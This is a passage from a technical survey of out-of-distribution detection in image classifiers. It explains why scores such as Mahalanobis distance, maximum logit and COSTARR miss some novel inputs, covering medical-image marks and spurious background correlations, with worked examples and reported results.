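A difference can reach a network's final features and still go undetected because the novelty score gives it too little weight. In the earlier toy problem, Mahalanobis distance detected the faint trace of $x_2$ because it divides each squared change by the training variance in that direction, which was tiny. The same division reduces the contribution of a change in a direction where the training features vary widely.

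### How dividing by variance discounts a change

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1 around a class mean. A new input matches the mean except for a shift of 10 in one feature. The shift adds a very different amount to the squared Mahalanobis distance depending on which feature it affects:

- First feature: 10²/100 = 1
- Second feature: 10²/1 = 100

The earlier threshold of about 6 for two Gaussian features accepts the first input and flags the second. An input would have to move about 24 units along the first feature to be flagged, but only 2.4 along the second.

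The same arithmetic applies to any number of correlated features. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) rewrites the squared distance as a sum over principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the training features vary along them:

$$\sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the class mean along component $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the training variance along it.

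This discount is often reasonable. If the moles in a skin dataset range from pale pink to dark brown, a slightly browner mole is not novel. But different changes to an image can move the features in the same direction. If a patch of ink moves them in the same direction as a change in mole colour, the ink gets the same low score as a browner mole.

Small changes are harder to detect when there are many features. Each direction adds 1 on average to a familiar input's squared distance. With 512 features, the total averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32, and 95% of familiar inputs fall below a threshold of about 566. A shift of 5 in a direction with variance 1 adds 25. A detector with two features would catch nearly every input with that shift, but a detector with 512 would catch about one in five.

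Ordinary Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight, which helps with some changes and harms others. Suppose one of the 512 features has variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the detectors would catch these shares of novel inputs:

| Change in the novel inputs | Mahalanobis distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 30 where the variance is 100 | 9% | 85% |
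| Shift of 5 where the variance is 1 | 19% | 6% |

The shift of 30 is three standard deviations, which would stand out if one looked at that feature alone. Mahalanobis distance mostly misses it because the shift adds only 9 to a total that varies by 32 anyway.

### Which directions carry the novelty

Studies of real networks have found novelty in both high-variance and low-variance directions. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined a classifier with 512 features. Using only the nine components with the most variance, it classified 94.1% of images correctly, compared with 20.5% using only the other 503. Yet novel inputs also varied more than familiar ones along the low-variance components. Directions that are nearly useless for classification can therefore reveal novelty, and dividing by variance gives them more weight.

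*MaRS* (2026) found a similar pattern in residuals, the part of a representation that a model of familiar data does not explain. Relative to the variance of familiar data, novel inputs deviated 1.64 times as much in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* found the opposite for a network that had to tell CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images it was trained on. Distances differed between the two datasets along the 120 components with the most variance but were nearly the same along the rest, which mostly added noise to the total. The paper's remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The two distances are almost equal in directions that have little to do with class, so they largely cancel there.

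The kind of novelty may explain the disagreement. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs of different things, so the novelty may lie mostly in the directions that separate classes. The 2020 study also included adversarial examples, images altered to mislead a network, and the alterations may disturb directions that no class uses.

### An oracle that has seen the novel images

Li and colleagues, whose network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks could hardly distinguish dogs from cats, also studied networks trained on all thousand ImageNet classes to find out how much of a detector's error comes from missing information and how much from poor weighting. They used two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants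 and animals).

For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features of both familiar and novel images, then tested it on images it had not seen. No real detector has labelled novel images to train on, so they treated the oracle's error, one minus its AUROC, as error that no feature-based method could avoid. Even the oracle made substantial errors on the harder datasets.

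They estimated how much error poor weighting causes by computing Mahalanobis distance over fewer directions. They computed principal components from the familiar and novel features together, tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number with the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions in the distance.

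The selection did not transfer from one kind of novelty to another. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Someone deploying a detector doesn't know which kind of novelty will appear, so they can't choose the right components in advance.

Methods that choose directions using only familiar data did not solve the problem. For the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits, did little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance.

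#### A worse model of familiar data can detect better

Li and colleagues also took the features of a ResNet-50, kept the class means fixed, and moved the covariance matrix in steps towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, even though the Gaussians fit the familiar features less and less accurately.

They explain how this can happen with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and novel values follow one with mean 2. Both have variance 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because the score also flags values near −2, which novel inputs almost never take. Scoring them by the value itself gives 0.92, but to choose that score, one must already know that novel values tend to be positive.

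#### Is the remaining error irreducible?

The claim that no feature-based method could beat the oracle is too strong, because the oracle is only a linear classifier. Suppose there is one feature, with two familiar classes at −5 and 5 and all novel inputs at 0. A linear classifier can only rank inputs in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so half the familiar inputs rank above the novel ones and half below, and the AUROC is 0.5. Distance to the nearest class mean separates the novel inputs from the familiar ones perfectly.

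Real features can have a similar layout. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) show several networks in which the known classes form clusters away from the centre of feature space and the novel classes mostly occupy the centre. Whether a linear classifier would miss this pattern depends on the network. In a standard ResNet, features cannot be negative, so inputs near the centre may have a lower total activation, which a linear classifier can measure.

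Some of the error may also come from the test data. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found ImageNet classes in 20% of Textures images. If a fifth of the "novel" images contained familiar classes and were indistinguishable from familiar images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.9.

In practice, Li and colleagues found that the oracle always outperformed the six standard scores they tested on twelve models. Even for the largest model, pretrained on internet images, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. These results are good evidence that existing scores use the features poorly, but establishing how much information the features lack would require testing more flexible classifiers.

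### Marks that do not resemble the object of interest

Medical images provide the best-studied case of a visible change that scores tend to discount. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Most methods detected a foreign mark better when it resembled the part of the image that matters for classification. This is surprising because researchers usually expect novelty to be harder to detect the more it resembles the training data.

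The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later studies found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it looks like what they are watching.

The largest tests used networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. The networks' training photographs contained no ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and the detectors had to flag photographs with ink or charts. Across all their datasets, Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the mark. They counted a colour as similar if it was close to the reddish brown of the average lesion. Red ink and red, orange and yellow charts were therefore similar, and green, purple and black ink were not.

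These are the AUROCs for three of the scores, using a ResNet-18:

| Score | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Charts, similar colour | Charts, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

When the colour was dissimilar, AUROC averaged over ink and charts fell by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. The paper counts methods that use the last feature layer as confidence-based, so its feature-based methods are mostly those that can use earlier layers. Softmax probability was less affected by colour than Mahalanobis distance, but did little better than chance on charts of any colour.

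#### Evidence that colour is responsible

Red charts might differ from blue ones in more than colour, for instance if different clinics used them. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts and left everything else in the photographs unchanged. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938, and giving the other charts the colour of an average lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Both changes are in the predicted direction, though the second is very small.

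The strongest evidence comes from chest X-rays, where researchers changed the training data instead of the mark. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and tested detection of small squares added at random positions. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they trained new networks on the same images with the heart darkened, AUROC instead fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright. The squares were the same kind in both experiments, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

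The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The large gap for ink depends on only 22 photographs with red ink, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. The paper averages over 25 trained networks, which reduces the variation between networks but cannot make up for having so few photographs. In the chart comparison, which uses many more images, the gap for Mahalanobis distance is much smaller.

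The results also depend on the layer. The paper reports the best layer for each kind of mark, and at some other layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

Tests on ink-marked metal nuts add little evidence, because they used just 16 images and the paper is inconsistent about whether blue or black ink is the similar colour.

#### Does variance weighting explain it?

Anthony and colleagues suggest that differences in colour move the features mainly along high-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance discounts. To test this, they measured how well each principal component of an early layer separated marks of similar colours from marks of dissimilar ones. Components with more variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47).

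This supports the explanation but leaves part of the effect unexplained. Nearest-neighbour distance does not divide by variance, yet its drop on ink was slightly larger than that of Mahalanobis distance. A related mechanism could account for this. If the training features are widely spread along some direction, an input that moves along it may land close to a stored training image.

Black ink may also change the features less than red ink does, because the network has learned to respond to lesion-like colours. That would be partial feature collapse, not a fault of the score. The accuracy results suggest that the ink has at least some effect on the features, since it can affect a network's answer only by changing them. The networks' accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink than on familiar ones, and 9 points lower with black ink. However, the photographs with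 ink also show different lesions, which may have been harder to classify.

Either way, a person overseeing the system would want these marks flagged. The detectors were worst at noticing some of the inputs on which the classifier made many more mistakes.

#### Partial fixes

To find the directions most sensitive to colour, Anthony and colleagues chose the five components that best separated similar from dissimilar colour charts. They then removed these components from the features and tested the result on ink. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.636 to 0.758 on dissimilar ink but hardly changed on similar ink.

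So directions chosen for one kind of novelty can carry over to another, unlike in the ImageNet study. But charts and ink are both coloured marks on photographs of skin, so carrying over between them is easier than from unfamiliar objects to textures. The method also requires labelled examples of novel marks, and it is sensitive to the number of components removed. With ten removed instead of five, the AUROC on dissimilar ink was 0.594, lower than with none removed. A different feature score, XOOD-M, got worse even with five removed.

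The success of this fix is somewhat puzzling, because removing directions that the score already gives little weight should make little difference. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, removing the first feature lowers the average squared distance by 1 for familiar inputs and by 2 for inputs with a shift of 10. One possibility is that a few familiar images lie very far out along the removed directions and look more novel than the ink does. Removing those directions would then help by lowering the scores of those familiar images.

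They also randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation during training. Light variation raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance to 0.856 on similar ink and 0.709 on dissimilar ink, so the gap remained. Heavy variation narrowed the gap slightly but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and for several other scores the results were worse.

Only one of the 40 methods showed no drop on either ink or charts, including the recoloured ones. It uses a separate diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and measures how badly that model reconstructs the input. It took almost five seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance.

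### Detecting missing features instead of new ones

Scores computed from logits discount changes in a different way. Dietterich and Guyer study the maximum logit score, which treats an input as novel when its highest logit is low. Their familiarity hypothesis is that this score mainly detects the absence of familiar features and hardly responds to new ones.

As a simplified example, suppose fur, whiskers and pointed ears each add 3 to the logit for "cat". A cat then gets a logit of 9, while an unfamiliar animal with fur but no whiskers or pointed ears gets 3. We can tell from the low logit that the animal is new, but only because it lacks two familiar features. If the animal also has a trunk, and the network has no feature for trunks, the trunk does not change the logit.

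#### Evidence from activations and blurred objects

One piece of evidence is that novel objects activate fewer features. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer found that images of those classes had about ten features with activations above 1, while images of the other four classes had about six.

This does not show that the missing features depend on the objects. To check, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses. They then blurred the object, but not the background, in each image of a familiar kind. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object.

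Next, they worked out which features lowered the maximum logit for the 857 novel images. Almost all the variation came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit. For the image with the strongest novelty score, the maximum logit dropped by about 7.5, and these features accounted for 6.2 of that. Features that respond to an object and count against the predicted class contributed only 0.13.

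This finding is not just a consequence of how the score works, because a logit can also fall when the input contains something that counts against the class. The score would then detect novelty by its presence, but that hardly happened in this network. Some novel images even activated the familiar features more strongly than familiar images usually do, and the score missed them.

#### Three predictions

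Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested each one.

They predicted that the maximum logit would detect novel classes better than Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features that are irrelevant to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.597 for Mahalanobis distance, and it also did better on four other tests. But this is weak support for the hypothesis, because the length of the feature vectors could also explain the difference. Novel images produced shorter feature vectors, and Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance tends to score those as familiar.

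They also predicted that hiding part of a familiar object would cause false alarms. Blurring the familiar objects lowered AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, so the score barely separated them from new ones. An overseer would probably regard a half-hidden bicycle as a familiar object that is hard to see.

Finally, they predicted that training on additional classes would help, because the network would learn more specific features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others during training raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, and Mahalanobis distance, which should improve if the network represents novelty better, still reached only 0.588. These two results suggest that the gain did not come from the extra classes teaching the network to represent the novelty itself.

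*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports further results that agree with the hypothesis. For a network trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise. One would expect the same result if detectors simply responded to distance, so it does little to favour the hypothesis over alternatives.

#### A new object beside a familiar one

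The hypothesis predicts a serious failure when a new object appears next to a familiar one. In the cat example, a photograph of a cat beside the unfamiliar animal still contains fur, whiskers and pointed ears, so the logit remains about 9. Dietterich and Guyer point out that such an image would pass as familiar, but they did not test this case.

Medical images with foreign marks come close to testing this, because the lesion or tissue is still there. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on images without such marks, then tested them on skin photographs with rulers and breast ultrasound images with written annotations. For a ResNet-18, the maximum logit was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.486 on rulers and 0.579 on annotations. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.769 on rulers, when computed from an early layer, and 0.771 on annotations.

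They also edited the marks out of all 478 images and compared the network's answers with and without them. In some cases the mark had made the network more confident. They suggest one reason is that a mark can resemble a pattern the network associates with a diagnosis. (Backgrounds that correlate with labels can have the same effect.) A mark like this adds familiar evidence, so a score based on missing familiar features would rate the image as less novel than it would without the mark.

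Mahalanobis distance was worse at predicting which diagnoses were wrong. On the ultrasound images, its AUROC for this task was 0.527, compared with 0.697 for the maximum logit. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend first rejecting images with a high Mahalanobis distance, then those with a low softmax probability. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and less affected by the marks, but the system rejected more images.

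For photographs with several objects, Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. This works only if the first step can locate unfamiliar kinds of objects. They propose developing detectors for anything that looks like interesting content, so that a region with content but few familiar features would count as novel.

The familiarity hypothesis and the Invisible Gorilla results seem to conflict, but they may be compatible because they concern different situations. The hypothesis implies that novelty is harder to detect when it resembles familiar things, yet red ink, which looks more like a lesion than black ink does, was easier to detect. When a new object replaces a familiar one, familiar features are missing, and resemblance restores some of them. Ink leaves the lesion in place, and red ink may activate lesion features in unusual amounts or combinations,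 which a feature distance can measure.

### Features that the output layer suppresses

Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the weakness of logit scores to small output weights. To classify accurately, a network needs to ignore features that matter only for other classes, so training makes many of these weights small. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the small weights also suppress information that could reveal a novel input.

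This extends the earlier point that features can change in some directions without affecting any logit. A feature that matters for recognising trucks may have almost no effect on the logit for "cat". If an input that resembles a cat also strongly activates the truck feature, the combination is unusual, but the maximum logit hardly changes.

Their score, COSTARR, uses each feature both before and after multiplication by its weight. For the predicted class $m$, it joins the two versions into one vector:

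$$C_m(x) = [\,F(x),\; F(x) \odot W_m\,]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the feature vector, $W_m$ holds the output weights for class $m$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. COSTARR measures the cosine similarity between this vector and its average over correctly classified training images of class $m$. It then rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the highest logit, also rescaled. A low result means the input is novel.

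For example, suppose cats have average features of (4, 0), and the weights for "cat" are 1 and 0.01. A strange input with features (4, 3) has a logit of 4.03, slightly higher than the average cat's 4. Multiplying its features by the weights gives (4, 0.03), nearly identical to the average cat's (4, 0). But the cosine similarity between its original features and the average cat's is only 0.8, and it is 0.88 when the original and weighted features are joined into one vector. COSTARR can therefore detect the difference without prior examples of novel inputs.

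Something similar happens in a large image network that Rabinowitz and colleagues examined. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the novel images most confidently assigned to that class. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the familiar images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

The COSTARR paper compares its method with five others on five ImageNet networks, using four sets of novel images. The main measure was the share of images handled correctly, which means classifying familiar images correctly and rejecting novel ones, with a threshold chosen beforehand on separate data. COSTARR did best in all 20 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. On NINCO, a dataset checked to exclude ImageNet classes, it scored 0.693 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.675 for the next best method, softmax probability. With a newer network, ConvNeXtV2-H, it scored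 0.756, compared with 0.755 for the next best method.

To test the attenuation hypothesis, they compared versions of COSTARR that used only the original features or only the weighted ones. This comparison used a measure that combines classification and rejection over all thresholds. On NINCO, the results were:

| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
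| Original features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

If small weights discarded a lot of useful information, the version with only weighted features should do much worse than the one with the original features. That happened only with ResNet-50. Even there, the low value of 0.365 may partly reflect wrong classifications of familiar images, because the reduced versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by the highest logit. In the two newer networks, adding the original features to the weighted ones gained at most 0.003, so suppression by small weights seems to explain little of their remaining error.

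## Detection failures caused by spurious correlations

A network can also miss a new object because of something familiar in the same image. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbird photographs show water. The water is a spurious feature, because it helps to predict the label but does not make a bird a waterbird. A photograph of a boat on a lake has much of what the classifier uses to recognise waterbirds, so the classifier may label it "waterbird" with high confidence. A novelty score based on that confidence will be low, even though the boat is new.

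### Two kinds of novel input

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this failure with a simple model of how images arise. Each image combines two groups of features:

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, determine the label, while the environmental features $z_e$, such as water, only tend to occur with it. The function $\tau$ turns both into pixels.

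Yang, Kar and colleagues divided images in a similar way, but in their proof the domain features were independent of the label, so an idealised learner would discard them. Here the environmental features help predict the label, so the network can lower its loss by using them.

A novel input shows something outside the training classes, but its surroundings may or may not be familiar:

- A spurious OOD input has an environment that occurs in training, such as a boat on water.
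- A non-spurious OOD input has an unfamiliar environment too, such as a cat indoors.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) argues that cases like the boat on water are not rare, because cameras tend to record anomalies in the same settings as normal objects. For example, a defective product appears on the same factory floor as products without defects.

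### Birds, hair and digits

Ming and colleagues tested their account first on Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. They varied the correlation $r$, the share of waterbirds that appear on water and of landbirds that appear on land. At $r = 0.5$ the background reveals nothing about the label. They trained a ResNet-18 at each setting and used the energy score to detect novel images. These are the FPR95 values, the shares of novel images that passed as familiar:

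| Novel images | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes of land and water (spurious) | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| House numbers | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |
| LSUN scenes | 22.60% | 43.30% | 52.68% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.69% | 43.22% | 57.40% |

Detection got worse as the correlation rose, but the evidence for this is weak for the spurious images. Their miss rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance, since each figure averages four runs with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points. The miss rates for the other three sets rose more, by 29 to 38 points. The network also missed 60% of the spurious images when there was no correlation, so a familiar background can hinder detection even if it does not predict the label.

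The spurious test images are photographs of land and water that are novel only because they contain no bird. A network that relied on the bird should easily detect them as novel, since they have none of a bird's features. But the network classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is good evidence that it relied on the background.

The second test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The network had to tell grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, while 82.9% of the others were women. Bald men served as the spurious OOD inputs. The network classified 86.5% of them as having grey hair, and the energy score accepted 71.28% of them as in-distribution, compared with 6% to 19% of images from the three non-spurious sets. The two kinds of OOD input differ in more than environment, because the non-spurious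 images are not portraits. With the correlation reduced to 0.7, the score still accepted 70.18% of the bald men.

The clearest results come from ColorMNIST, in which handwritten digits have coloured backgrounds. The network learned to tell 0 from 1. The spurious inputs were new objects, digits other than 0 and 1, on the same red, purple, green and pink backgrounds. When colour was unrelated to the digit, 5.40% of them passed as familiar. When 90% of zeros were on red or purple and 90% of ones on green or pink, 30.45% passed. The standard deviations were 2 and 10 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

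#### A detector that looks almost perfect

Ming and colleagues then compared scores on networks trained on data with a strong spurious correlation. The Gram score in this table compares products of pairs of activations with the values those products take in training. "Other" means non-spurious inputs, and all figures are FPR95.

| Score | Digits, spurious | Digits, other | Birds, spurious | Birds, other | Hair, spurious | Hair, other |
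|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 42.99% | 3.15% | 74.68% | 47.53% | 83.70% | 22.60% |
| Energy | 30.45% | 7.65% | 74.22% | 37.35% | 71.28% | 13.94% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.97% | 0.04% | 69.35% | 0.80% | 78.75% | 2.33% |
| Gram | 4.33% | 0.05% | 58.25% | 0.65% | 81.21% | 3.11% |

On Waterbirds, Mahalanobis distance missed 0.80% of non-spurious inputs (house numbers and unrelated scenes) but 69.35% of spurious ones. Tests on only the non-spurious inputs would have made the detector look nearly perfect.

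Even the low figures may somewhat overstate how well detection works. Zhang and Ranganath point out that Ming and colleagues combined features from all the network's layers, which requires some novel images for tuning.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

Ming and colleagues also prove that inputs with no class evidence can get any level of confidence. They consider two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and Gaussian features:

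$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The training data come from several environments. The invariant features behave the same way in all of them, but $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there are no more environments than environmental features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. Then some direction $p$ of length one makes $p^\top \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ equal the same positive number $\beta$ in every environment.
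2. If a feature has mean $m$ in one class, mean $-m$ in the other and variance $s^2$ in both, a value of $u$ adds $2mu/s^2$ to the log odds of the first class. The projected feature $p^\top z_e$ therefore adds $2\beta\, p^\top z_e$, whatever the environment. A method that looks for cues with the same meaning in every environment would accept this one.
3. Now take a novel input whose invariant part is orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so that it favours neither class. Only the background remains, and if $\eta$ is the share of inputs in class 1, the classifier's probability is

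$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-2\beta\, p^\top z_e - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}$$

4. Solving for the background that gives confidence $c$ yields

$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}$$

With balanced classes and $\beta = 1$, a value of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 99$, about 2.3, gives 99% confidence, and a value of 1.1 gives 90%. The input contains no evidence about its class in either case.

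Ordinary training can strongly favor learning such a shortcut. If the classes are balanced and the shortcut separates them better than the invariant features do, a classifier that uses only the shortcut has a lower expected loss than one that uses only the invariant features.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, the projected feature averages 1 for class 1 and −1 for the other class. About 10% of backgrounds drawn as in training would fall beyond 2.3 in either direction and give at least 99% confidence. With $\sigma_e = 2$, the averages are 4 and −4, and about 80% would.

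Whether a detector misses these inputs also depends on how confident the classifier is about familiar ones. To see how much, suppose $\sigma_e = 1$ and there is one invariant feature with variance 1. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the detector accepts these shares of inputs with a familiar background and no class evidence:

| Class means of the invariant feature | Novel inputs accepted |
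|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 88% |
| −2 and 2 | 36% |
| −3 and 3 | less than 0.01% |

The theorem holds in all three cases, but in the third, familiar inputs provide so much class evidence that a background alone hardly ever matches their confidence. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often detection fails in practice.

The theorem also applies only to scores based on the predicted probability. It fixes the difference between the two logits but not their overall level, which the energy score depends on, and it does not limit how far the features can be from the training data. For example, if the class means are −3 and 3, a novel input at 0 on the invariant feature is already three standard deviations from both.

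### Why distances can fail too

Zhang and Ranganath give a separate explanation for distance scores. Suppose some features describe the object and others the background, with no correlation between the two groups within a class. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a sum:

$$s(x) = d_{\text{object}}^2 + d_{\text{background}}^2$$

For a new object on a familiar background, the second term has roughly the same value as for a training image, so only the first term can reveal the novelty, and the second adds noise.

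The noise can be large. In the earlier example with 512 features, Mahalanobis distance caught only 19% of inputs with a shift of 5 standard deviations. If 500 of those features described the background, a detector that used only the other 12 would catch about 95%.

Irrelevant features can impair detection even when the estimate of the feature distribution is perfect. This happens in the example, where novel and familiar features overlap and the Gaussian is exactly right. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure to imperfect estimates and suggest that a perfect estimate would detect the novelty if the features contained the necessary information, which is too optimistic when novel and familiar features overlap.

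In this argument, a familiar background is enough to cause detection failures, whether or not it predicts the label. The experiments are fairly consistent with this. When Zhang and Ranganath applied Mahalanobis distance to the final features alone, its AUROC on spurious inputs was poor but stayed fairly steady as the correlation rose, while the AUROC of softmax probability fell.

A correlation can still harm distance scores by crowding out useful features, as colour did to shape in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. If a network learns to recognise water but learns little about birds, the first term in the sum may be small for a boat as well.

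### Familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

The same reliance on background can make a familiar object look new. In the theorem's example with class means of −1 and 1, a typical waterbird on land gets log odds of 2 from the bird and −2 from the background, which cancel and leave the classifier with 50% confidence. A boat that provides no class evidence, on a typical water background, gets log odds of 2 and a confidence of 88%, so a detector based on confidence would flag the waterbird before the boat.

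In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) measured this error with photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have outlined every object. They trained a network on 12 classes and used its softmax probability to detect objects from six other classes. With the original photographs, the AUROC was 0.672. When they pasted the known objects onto backgrounds from other images, the AUROC fell to 0.590, and accuracy on the known classes fell from 80.1% to 69.3%.

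Anthony and colleagues argue that detectors should flag some changes in appearance, so not every such alarm is an error. But Zhang and Ranganath note that people in a factory want alerts about defects, not about working products in new settings.

#### Separate averages for common and rare backgrounds

Distance scores that use a single mean for each class can reject a familiar bird as novel and also accept a novel object as familiar. Suppose one feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is 2 for water backgrounds and −2 for land backgrounds. If 90% of birds appear on their usual background, the class means are (1, 1.6) and (−1, −1.6). A waterbird on land, at (1, −2), is 2.04 from the nearest mean. A boat on water that scores 0 on the bird feature, at (0, 2), is only 1.08 from the nearest mean.

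Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this with a score called SPROD, which requires no labels for the backgrounds. It works in three stages:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each class, after scaling every vector to length one.
2. Assign each training image to the nearest mean. Within each class, average the correctly assigned images separately from those assigned to another class, which probably share that other class's background.
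3. Move each image to the nearest average within its own class and recompute the averages.

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest of these averages. In the example (leaving out the scaling), the waterbird on land is closer to the landbird average, so stage 2 identifies it and gives such birds their own average at (1, −2). Waterbirds then have a distance of 0 on either background, while the boat has a distance of 1.

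SPROD had the best average results over five tests, all with a pretrained ResNet-50. These are the FPR95 values:

| Novel images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: scenes without birds | 87.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CelebA: bald men | 98.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| UrbanCars: backgrounds without cars | 97.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo: two unseen animals | 83.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
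| Spurious ImageNet: cues without the object | 74.1% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

Waterbirds is now nearly solved by this measure, but the animal photographs are closer to the case of a boat on a lake because they show new animals in settings that also occur in training. SPROD still accepted 70% of them. Some of the difficulty may come from the animals looking alike rather than from the backgrounds.

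Spurious ImageNet shows that the problem occurs in real photographs as well as pasted images. The dataset consists of photographs of things such as bird feeders and graffiti that networks consistently assign to particular ImageNet classes, even though the class's own object is absent. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that AI models that describe images in words make a related error, mentioning absent objects more often when the image contains strong spurious cues.

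### Does training against shortcuts restore detection?

If a shortcut causes the failure, training the network not to use it should help, though how much depends on the method and the test. Baselines vary too much between papers to compare their final figures. For example, Mahalanobis distance accepted 69% of the spurious Waterbirds images in Ming and colleagues' experiments, 49% in Zohrabi and colleagues' experiments, and 94% in Regmi's *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (2024). Zhang and Ranganath found that results on Waterbirds depend even on the random seed used to generate the images. Comparisons before and after training within one paper are more informative.

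#### Early failures

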